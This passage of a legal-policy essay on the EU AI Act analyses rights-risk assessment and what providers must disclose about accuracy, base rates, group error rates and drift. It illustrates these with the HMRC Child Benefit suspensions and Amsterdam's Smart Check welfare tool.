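The assessment begins with planning, scoping and identifying risks, then moves to analysing and managing them. The assessor assigns levels of likelihood and severity to each affected right and does not average the results across rights.

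The Catalan Data Protection Authority's 2025 model, which Mantelero helped develop, shows how such levels can work. Likelihood combines the probability of an adverse effect with exposure, the share of the relevant population it could reach. Severity combines the gravity of the effect with the effort people would need to overcome it. Each has four levels, from low to very high, and tables combine them into a result for each right.

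The benefits tool shows why averaging impact ratings across rights would mislead. Suppose an assessor rated the tool's impact on data protection as low, because it deletes the audio, and its impact on effective remedy as very high. If those levels counted as 1 and 4, the average would be 2.5, roughly medium. But neither right faces a medium impact, and the low impact on data protection does little for a claimant who cannot appeal. Separate ratings let the provider see which right needs a safeguard or a warning.

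Assigning the levels still takes judgement, even with a table, and two careful assessors might disagree on whether a lost interview is of medium or high gravity. Exposure also depends on the population in which it is measured. If the CV tool harms only nurses returning from parental leave, exposure may look low because they may be only 3% of all applicants, but it could be very high among returning nurses. For discrimination, it is more sensible to measure exposure within the affected group, because measuring it across all applicants would make a bias look less serious the smaller the group it harmed.

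For Article 13, the ratings are most useful for deciding which circumstances to list first and explain most fully. A low rating does not by itself justify leaving out a circumstance, because the circumstances clause sets no minimum level of risk.

### Can product-safety methods deal with rights?

Mantelero's method borrows its vocabulary from product safety, and many scholars doubt that it suits fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act* (2025), Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that combining the legal traditions of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it does not account for their structural differences. Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi go further in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, arguing that the Act's move away from the rights-based approach of data protection law undermines its ability to protect human rights.

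The two traditions differ most clearly in what they regard as acceptable. An engineer may accept that a machine will injure one user in ten million, if nobody can feasibly make it safer. A court deciding whether a hospital discriminated against a nurse who applied for a job does not consider how many other applicants the hospital treated fairly. The Charter also allows no justification for some interferences, such as torture.

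Harmonised standards may not solve the problem. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that these standards are meant under EU law to remain technical and not involve political judgement. Deciding how much bias against returning nurses is acceptable is not a purely technical question.

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers criticises the Act on other grounds, including its lack of a risk-benefit analysis. If he is right, a provider has to decide whether a risk is acceptable without formally considering the system's benefits. A court reviewing an interference with a right would normally start with the purpose of the interference.

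Others think the combination can work. Marion Ho-Dac, in an article whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog (2026), argues that the Act may create a new "human rights risk-based approach". This approach would keep the methods of product safety but use them to protect a wider range of interests, expressed as fundamental rights. She also proposes ways to put it into practice, so she is arguing only that it can succeed.

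Georgios Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, is more confident. He argues that rights serve as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" throughout the Act. For example, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident, just as an injury can. Authorities can also require a provider to correct or withdraw a system even when the only risk is to fundamental rights. He accepts that implementation will bring difficulties.

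Pavlidis shows that rights have legal consequences under the Act, but this does not fully answer the critics. A trigger determines when an authority should act, while Article 9(5) still requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. For that decision, FRA suggests a better final step than comparing scores: asking whether the interference is necessary and whether its benefits justify it, considering alternatives that do not use AI. Courts already ask similar questions about limits on rights. A provider can only partly answer these questions, because the benefits and alternatives vary between deployers.

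Mantelero partly agrees with the critics. In a book chapter, he describes the weakness of a primarily risk-based approach that does not put AI-specific principles at the centre of the law (Mantelero, 2025). This view is compatible with designing a risk method, because levels of likelihood and severity can help a provider decide what to fix first within the limits that legal principles set.

The criticism is strongest against the judgement that a residual risk is acceptable. It is weaker against the circumstances clause, which does not require the provider to weigh one person's rights against another's or against the system's benefits. To write a useful warning about parental leave, the provider only has to recognise that the ranking may disadvantage women, estimate how likely and serious that disadvantage is, and tell the hospital.

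Even that depends on the provider noticing the problem. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that the law leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress. Most providers of Annex III systems will check their own compliance before sale. If the provider of a dialect tool never considers the right to asylum, its risk file will omit that right, and no outside body has to read the file before the tool goes on the market.

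## Error rates as a source of risk to fundamental rights

The Act requires providers to measure their systems' errors, so a provider is unlikely to overlook that its system makes mistakes, though it may overlook that a right is at stake. It can more easily misjudge how many people those mistakes will affect, because that number depends on the population as well as the system and can be large even when accuracy is high.

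Suppose a benefits authority buys a tool for finding wrongful claims, meaning claims by people who are not entitled to the money, whether they are dishonest or forgot to report a change. The tool scores every claim the authority is paying and flags those with high scores, which officials then review.

### Is the review tool high-risk?

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this point to a system that checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and flags some for investigation. The system is high-risk even though a case handler decides whether an application is fraudulent, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

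That example concerns new applications, while the review tool deals with claims already in payment. The difference should not matter, because the European Commission accepts that an authority may evaluate eligibility after a preliminary decision to pay, and an authority can only revoke or reclaim a benefit it has already granted. Point 5(a) also has no exception for detecting financial fraud, unlike point 5(b) on credit scoring.

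The provider also could not rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk. That exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and predicting from personal data who is claiming wrongly is profiling. The tool is therefore high-risk, and Article 13 applies.

### What the figures measure

The authority pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 (1%) are not entitled to them. The tool flags 90% of those 1,000 people and 5% of the other 99,000, so it flags 900 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly.

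| Measure | Meaning | Review tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all claims that the tool classifies correctly | 94,950 of 100,000, or about 95% |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrongful claims that it flags | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of entitled claimants whom it wrongly flags | 4,950 of 99,000, or 5% |
| Share of flags that are correct, or precision | Share of flagged claims that are wrongful | 900 of 5,850, or about 15% |

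About 85% of the people the tool flags are entitled to their money, even though the tool is 95% accurate. An official who hears the accuracy figure could easily assume that a flagged claim is 95% likely to be wrongful. Accuracy is a poor guide here because wrongful claims are so rare that a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, though it would find none of them.

The share of correct flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are wrongful:

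share of correct flags = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 94.95% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% | 94.75% |
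| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 92.5% |

When the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, the share of flags that are correct more than triples, while accuracy falls slightly. Developers often train and test on data with roughly equal numbers of each kind of case, as in the last row. A provider that did this could truthfully report that 95% of its tool's flags were correct in testing, even though most of the tool's flags would be wrong when used by an authority with a 1% base rate.

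The results also depend on the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a claim. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the sensitivity to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%. At a base rate of 1%, the tool flags 600 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 38% of the people it flags have made wrongful claims. The number of entitled people under review falls by four-fifths, but the tool misses 400 wrongful claims instead of 100. Which threshold is better depends on how the authority weighs lost money against the burden on entitled people.

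A tool is well calibrated if, among claims that it scores at 70%, about 70% are wrongful. Calibration can fail when the base rate changes. Suppose a provider calibrates its tool on data in which half the claims are wrongful, and the tool gives a claim a score of 95%. The odds are then 19 to 1 that the claim is wrongful. If only 1% of claims are wrongful where the tool is used, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. This assumes that wrongful claims and other claims each look the same there as in the provider's data.

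### How the provisions divide the work

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It does not set a minimum figure or specify which measure to use. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the appliedAI Institute, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but only "as appropriate".

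Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The accuracy clause in Article 13 also requires the provider to state the level that deployers can expect, so a test result is not enough if the provider has reason to expect a different result in use.

| Provision | What it requires of the review tool's provider |
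|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | Make the tool accurate enough for selecting benefit claims |
| Article 15(3) | Declare the relevant measures and their values |
| Accuracy clause | State what results to expect in use, and what may change them |
| Circumstances clause | Describe the conditions in which wrong flags may put claimants' rights at risk |

A provider could argue that the base rate falls outside the accuracy clause. The clause covers circumstances that may affect the expected level of accuracy, and overall accuracy is almost the same at a base rate of 1% as at 5%. If it declares only overall accuracy, sensitivity and the false positive rate, the provider can say that the base rate barely affects any declared figure.

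This argument depends on which measures the provider chooses, but Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the relevant ones. Article 3, in the text AGORA reproduces, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The review tool's purpose is to select claims worth reviewing, so the share of its flags that are correct is a relevant measure. The base rate has a large effect on that share, so it falls under the accuracy clause once the provider declares the share.

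Even if this reply failed, the circumstances clause would cover the base rate, because it applies to any circumstance that may lead to a risk to rights and does not depend on a measure. The low base rate is also easy to foresee. Most people who receive a benefit are entitled to it, and some authorities publish estimates of how much they overpay. A competent provider would know before selling the tool that wrongful claims are rare, and could work out the consequences with the formula above.

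The most useful error measure depends on the system's purpose. In the review tool, wrong flags are the main threat to claimants' rights, while missed claims mostly cost the authority money. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems under point 5(a) also include one that evaluates who is eligible for preventive screening, such as mammograms, and suggests invitations. Eligible people whom this system misses may lose access to health care, so sensitivity matters more.

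### The rights behind a wrong flag

A wrong flag can affect several rights in the Charter. If the authority suspends payment, the suspension affects the claimant's right to social security and social assistance (Article 34). If officials demand bank statements or medical records, they interfere with her rights to private life and data protection (Articles 7 and 8). A claimant who cannot find out why the tool flagged her may struggle to challenge the result, which affects her right to an effective remedy (Article 47).

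According to Recital 58 of the Act, people who apply for or receive public assistance are typically dependent on it and "in a vulnerable position" in relation to the authorities. Even a short interruption in that assistance could therefore be serious.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the authority does next. If an official checks the file without contacting the claimant and finds nothing wrong, the interference is slight. If the authority stops payments before reviewing the cases, all 4,950 wrongly flagged people lose income for a time. Even if payments continue during the review and officials correct 98% of the wrong flags, 99 entitled people will lose their benefit.

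### Child Benefit and airline records

A recent British case shows what can happen when an authority acts on flags before checking them. It is only an analogy, because the AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, the method compared records and may not have involved AI, and staff rather than software decided to suspend payments. The main account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

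HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose their entitlement, but some do not report the move. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to compare claimants' details with airline passenger data and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office warned that the data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines had recorded intended journeys, including trips that passengers later cancelled, and a person who flew out and came home by ferry appeared not to have returned.

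HMRC tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff removed 12% of the matches because payroll records showed the claimant still had a job in the UK. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible. It regarded this result as support for suspending payments as soon as it opened an enquiry.

The other 39% of the families on the list were entitled to their money. They numbered about 1,400, less than 1% of the sample, so the list contained this share of errors even with a false positive rate of under 1%.

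HMRC extended the scheme in August 2025 but dropped the initial payroll check, because experienced staff were not available and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. The travel data also covered five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. As of April 2026, it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible and 38% as ineligible, and about 3% of the enquiries were still open. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, which uses slightly earlier figures, reports that around 13,700 families had their payments wrongly suspended. One of these families had missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

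Claimants told journalists of lost income, demands for repayment and distress. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. Residents of Northern Ireland were especially likely to be flagged wrongly, because many flew out from there and returned through Ireland, across a land border that the flight data did not cover. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

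The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended payments for "more eligible claimants than it needed to" and had not adequately considered the effect on them. HMRC's internal audit found that no senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme, and that staff had dropped the payroll check without a formal risk assessment. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said in its *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* that HMRC "did not strike the right balance" between detecting fraud and managing the effects on claimants.

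The watchdog reported HMRC's estimate that the first rollout had saved £60 million and, without rejecting the method, urged HMRC to keep trying new approaches. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the initial payroll check and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending any payment.

The 61% from the pilot excludes claimants whom the payroll check had already removed. When the National Audit Office included them, it found that 54% of the pilot's matches were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, which may have allowed some ineligible claimants to keep their benefit. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so its ineligible cases may include some families who were entitled to the benefit.

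If a company sold a similar tool in the EU and it counted as a high-risk AI system, the payroll check would be an obvious thing to include in the instructions. It falls under the accuracy clause because the 61% figure depended on it. It also falls under the circumstances clause because, without it, more entitled families would lose their income if the authority suspended payments immediately.

### Is error alone a circumstance?

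One can reasonably argue that an error rate does not fall under the circumstances clause. Every statistical system makes errors, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, not perfection. If providers had to disclose the mere possibility of error under the circumstances clause, every set of instructions would contain the same uninformative sentence. The Act also has a separate clause for accuracy, and an error rate looks more like a limitation of the system than a circumstance of its use.

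Case law on air passengers gives this view some support. In *Ligue des droits humains* (Case C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a directive under which national authorities automatically screen passenger records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court said that such analysis necessarily has "some margin of error". In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people identified by the screening proved to be wrong matches when checked individually. That share is close to the review tool's error rate at a base rate of 1%.

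The Court accepted that so many wrong matches limited the system's suitability, but held that they did not make it unsuitable. FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19* records that the Court found nothing to affect the directive's validity once it had interpreted the directive in line with the Charter. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, an article from the digital rights network EDRi, argues instead that the error rate should itself have been "ample evidence" of unsuitability.

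The Court has the stronger argument about usefulness. A list on which one person in six is a correct match can be very useful if the people sought are extremely rare. The review tool is similar. If officials picked 5,850 claims at random, they would expect to find about 59 wrongful ones, whereas the tool's list contains 900.

But a useful system can still endanger rights, and the judgment does not justify withholding information about errors. The Court ruled on whether a law was valid, not on what a supplier must tell a customer. It also held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on proper human verification of the matches. Officials can hardly verify matches properly if they believe most are correct when most are wrong.

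The opposite view is that a predictable rate of wrongful decisions is the clearest possible case of a foreseeable circumstance. Providers usually have to judge whether a harm might occur, but in this case the provider can estimate before the sale how many entitled people its tool will flag. A risk that will almost certainly materialise easily satisfies the words "may lead to".

This view is right about the review tool but too broad as a general rule. A deployer cannot use the bare fact that a system sometimes errs, and that fact belongs in the accuracy figures. An error rate becomes part of a circumstance when it combines with a condition of use, such as a low base rate, a low threshold or a policy of immediate suspension, in a way that may affect someone's rights. One such circumstance is that, where about 1% of claims are wrongful, most of the claimants the tool flags will be entitled to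 payment. This gives the authority a reason to check before it stops a payment.

An authority needs a tool's error rates to judge whether the tool makes more mistakes than officials do. Providers may reply that officials make mistakes too, and perhaps more of them, but this has little bearing on disclosure. It is relevant to whether the residual risk is acceptable and whether the authority should buy the tool.

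### Evidence for an expected figure

There is still little guidance on how to demonstrate accuracy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) observes that few concrete methods exist for turning the Act's requirements into checks. The only check its own scheme lists under accuracy and uncertainty is whether confidence scores match the model's performance, though the paper does not present the scheme as exhaustive. The review tool could pass that check on balanced test data and still mislead an authority.

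The checklist *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, asks for documented "accuracy, error rates and limits". This is closer to what an authority needs, but it is a yes-or-no question, and a provider could answer yes without having tested the tool on a realistic population. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in other parts of Article 15, so its text alone will not settle what a good test involves.

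The Act's definition of testing data is a useful starting point. Such data serve for an "independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before sale. The provider should therefore test on claims that it did not use to build the tool. They should resemble the claims the tool will score in use, or the provider should adjust the results to the base rates it expects among its customers. It also needs to state the threshold behind each figure and test any other thresholds that customers can select. (Differences between groups and changes after deployment require further tests.)

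The provider must also know which claims were actually wrongful, and past investigations are an unreliable guide. Officials usually investigate only suspicious claims, so their files contain little about wrongful claims that nobody suspected. To estimate sensitivity, the provider needs careful investigations of a random sample of claims, including unflagged ones. HMRC's figures show that even investigators can misclassify people if they accept weak evidence or treat a failure to reply as ineligibility.

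When the base rate is low, such samples must be large, and therefore expensive, to measure sensitivity precisely. In a random sample of 2,000 claims, only about 20 would be wrongful at a base rate of 1%. If the tool flagged 18 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The same sample would contain about 1,980 entitled claimants, so a measured false positive rate of 5% would have a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%. The provider could therefore be fairly confident about how often the tool flags entitled people, but much less confident about what share of wrongful claims it finds.

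A small provider may not be able to afford a larger sample, and authorities may be unable to share their files, but the provider can still report the range instead of a single figure and state which population the sample came from. If it has tested the tool only on balanced or artificial data, it has no direct evidence of how the tool will perform on real claims and should not present the test result as the accuracy an authority can expect.

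## Errors that differ between groups and change after deployment

The review tool's 5% false positive rate is an average over everyone entitled to a benefit. The tool could have that average while wrongly flagging 4% of claimants with steady jobs and 12% of seasonal workers. The rate may also hold only for the year in which the provider measured it. A provider that knows the average therefore still has to ask how error rates differ between groups and how long those rates will hold.

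### When a provider may leave out a group

In the European Commission's current text of Article 13, point (b)(v) requires the instructions to state how well the system performs for particular people or groups it is meant to assess. Point (b)(vi) requires specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. For the review tool, the instructions might specify that income records must be no more than three months old, or disclose that the training claims came from large cities, where few people do seasonal farm work.

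Both points apply only "when appropriate", a phrase the Act does not explain. The better reading is that this is an objective test, met if a deployer needs the figures to use the system properly. If providers could decide as they preferred, they could withhold the figures that made their tools look bad.

On this reading, a provider can sometimes defend leaving out separate figures for different groups. A system that controls pressure in a water network has no groups of people to compare, and the provider of a tool for reviewing pensions need not report on students. If competent tests found no meaningful difference between two groups, the provider can probably leave out the separate figures, although a sentence naming the groups it compared would help the authority. The omission is much harder to defend if the provider never ran the comparison.

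The circumstances clause has no such qualifier. If a provider knows or can foresee that its tool wrongly flags seasonal workers more often than others, and that this may put their rights at risk, the provider must disclose this even if it has no precise figure. The clause also covers foreseeable misuse, whereas point (b)(v) covers only the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

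Equal figures can also mislead, because group figures are worth little without evidence that the tool can do its job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms with fictitious résumés and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives nearly everyone the same score will treat all groups alike without evaluating anyone.

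### Getting sensitive data lawfully

To compare groups, a provider usually needs to know who belongs to each one. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age, sex and nationality are not special categories, so a provider can test for differences between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

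The exception for bias testing was in Article 10(5) of the original Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a. The exception requires strict necessity and six other conditions.

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What it means for the review tool's provider |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It must first consider testing with invented claims |
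| Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | It replaces names with codes and blocks other uses of the data |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised testers with a duty of confidentiality can open the file |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | It cannot send the file to an outside auditor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It may need new data to repeat the test a year later |
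| Records of why the processing was strictly necessary | It must write down why other data would not do |

The main change is that deployers of high-risk systems may now use the exception, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, although Article 4a(2) does not oblige them to test. A benefits authority could therefore check the review tool on its own claimants. Article 4a already applies, more than a year before Article 13 does. According to Recital 9, the purpose is to let providers look for bias while they prepare for the high-risk requirements.

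The Commission's proposal required only that the processing be "necessary". In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advise on EU data protection law, recommended keeping "strictly necessary", and the final text does. Their opinion is not binding. The two bodies also stressed that all the conditions of the General Data Protection Regulation continue to apply, and that data protection authorities are the first to supervise such processing.

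How far a provider can rely on the exception depends on the tool. The provider of the CV-sorting tool can test it with pairs of invented CVs, and where that test is good enough, the provider is not allowed to use sensitive data instead. The review tool scores people's histories of income and addresses, and its provider can hardly invent realistic histories for an ethnic group without knowing how that group's real histories differ from other people's.

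The ban on transfers then causes a practical difficulty, because the authority has the claims but the provider has the expertise. To get around this, the authority can run the provider's tests and return only totals. Amsterdam did this for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It worked, but slowly, and the journalists had to trust totals they could not check against individual records.

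### Six wrong flags among 60 people

Even with lawful data, a provider may have too little of it. Suppose it tests the review tool on entitled claimants from two groups.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled claimants tested | 2,000 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 6 |
| Measured false positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| 95% confidence interval | About 4.1% to 6.0% | About 4.7% to 20.1% |

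The measured rate is twice as high in the smaller group, but the true rate there could be about the same as in the larger group or four times as high. If the smaller group's true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain six or more wrong flags about 8% of the time.

The provider therefore knows only that its tool made twice as many mistakes in the smaller group in a test, and that the test was too small to rule out a large difference.

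It is harder to say whether the doubled rate is foreseeable. If a provider compared 20 such groups and none of them really differed, one or two would probably show a gap like this by chance. Counting every such gap as foreseeable would fill the instructions with false alarms. This is a good reason not to report the gap as a fact, but it doesn't justify ignoring it, since a competent provider would collect more data. If the rate were still 10% among 600 people, the interval would narrow to about 7.8% to 12.7%, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

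The doubled rate should count as foreseeable if there is a reason to expect it besides the six flags. For example, the training data may contain few people from the smaller group, or their incomes may be irregular in a way that resembles undeclared work. If there is no such reason and the provider cannot get more data, it should disclose that it tested only 60 people from this group and cannot exclude a much higher error rate. An authority that knows this can check flags for this group more carefully.

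"No statistically significant difference" would be a true description of the result, but many officials would take it to mean that there was no difference. The group is so small that even if the tool had wrongly flagged none of the 60 people, the interval would still extend to about 6%, which is higher than the rate measured in the larger group. If providers had to disclose only proven differences, the smallest groups would get the least protection, because their differences are the hardest to prove.

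### Why a tool cannot be fair by every measure

More data would establish how large a difference is but not whether the tool is fair, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

Suppose the provider tunes the review tool so that, in each of two groups, it finds 60% of the wrongful claims and 60% of its flags are correct. Wrongful claims make up 10% of all claims in group A and 20% in group B.

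| Per 1,000 claimants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 100 | 200 |
| Entitled claimants | 900 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 10% |

An entitled claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to face a wrongful investigation, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. No programming error causes this. Let p be the base rate, TPR the sensitivity and PPV the share of flags that are correct. The tool correctly flags a share p × TPR of all claims. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who are entitled, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

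FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 0.11 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates must also differ unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives.

The provider could instead equalise the false positive rate at 4.4% and keep the sensitivity at 60%. About 77% of flags in group B would then be correct, against 60% in group A, so officials would be wrong to trust flags equally in both groups. The formula does not determine which inequality is worse. The false positive rate matters most to people who risk a needless investigation, while an official deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know how often flags are correct.

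The base rates may themselves be biased, because they usually come from past investigations. If officials investigated group B more often or more thoroughly, they would have found more wrongful claims there even if both groups behaved alike. A provider should not explain away a high false positive rate with a base rate that may result from the same bias.

A provider therefore cannot correctly tell an authority only that its tool is "fair to all groups". It has to say which rate it equalised and which rates still differ. It can often foresee an unequal false positive rate before running any test. If it knows that base rates differ and has tuned its flags to be equally reliable, it can work this out from the formula.

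Even though some inequality is unavoidable, it is worth disclosing, because its size and which group bears it depend on choices that the provider made and the authority may want to change.

The circumstances clause covers anything that "may lead to" a risk, which requires much less than a finding of discrimination. This answers a different objection, based on the researcher Hilde Weerts's remark that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. She is quoted in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, a Dutch university's news site. Her point is fair for legal findings, since a court would look at what the authority did and whether it could justify it.

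### Smart Check in the test and in live use

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about these conflicts and tried to deal with them. Its tool, Smart Check, scored welfare applications by how far they seemed to merit investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story. The city trained the tool on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. (Since the city built the tool for itself, it would have been both provider and deployer under the Act, whose high-risk rules did not yet apply.)

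Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The tool looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The figures imply that caseworkers had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data to merit investigation. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

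It then ran the tool on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, without any consequences for the applicants. The tool was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. The city responded by reweighting the training data, and the gap almost disappeared. Among applications that had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the opposite among the rest.

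In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted tool on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The tool now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others and women 22% more often than men, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The city stopped the pilot that November and went back to its caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were also biased against women and Dutch nationals.

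Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports can explain the excess of flags. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. This does not explain the reversal, some of which may be due to chance. For illustration, if the tool had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time with no real difference between the groups. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists.

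The case is still good evidence about what providers can foresee. A provider that has corrected a bias in testing should now expect that the correction may fail on live cases, even if it cannot predict which group will be disadvantaged. Correcting one difference can also enlarge another. After the reweighting, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not looked at parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave discrimination against, for example, women with a migration background. Such combined groups are also the smallest, so discrimination against them is the least likely to show up in tests.

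Disclosures can also become outdated. In the Dutch public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A public register is not a set of instructions for use, but a provider's instructions would no longer be correct if they kept such a sentence after a pilot like Amsterdam's.

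### When the cases or the model change

A system's performance can change because the world around it has changed, which engineers call drift. The people it assesses may change, as when a factory closes and many first-time claimants apply. The meaning of the data may change too. Suppose irregular income used to be a good sign of undeclared work, and a new law then lets claimants earn money from delivery apps while keeping their benefit. The review tool keeps flagging irregular income, and its false positive rate among delivery workers rises from 5% to 15%. If delivery workers are 1,000 of the 10,000 entitled claimants and the rate for the rest stays at 5%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%. An authority that watched only the overall rate might not notice the increase among delivery workers.

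After deployment, claimants may learn which answers attract an investigation, and officials may stop questioning the tool's flags. The tool can also shape its own future data. If officials investigate only flagged claims and the provider retrains the tool on the results, the new data will cover the groups the tool already flags in detail but leave out the wrongful claims it missed. Article 4a(2) singles out this kind of bias, where a system's outputs "influence inputs for future operations".

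A provider can foresee that benefit rules will change, even though it cannot foresee every new law or factory closure. It also knows which of its system's inputs depend on those rules, and it can disclose that dependence on the first day. Article 13(3)(c) separately requires it to describe changes it has planned, such as yearly retraining.

The most abrupt change in errors may come from a supplier. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 large language models as recruiters. It used about 6,000 real US job advertisements and pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans. Each model decided, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview to the candidates in 24,024 pairs.

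| Model | Released | Difference in interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No significant difference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant difference |

GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names or men.

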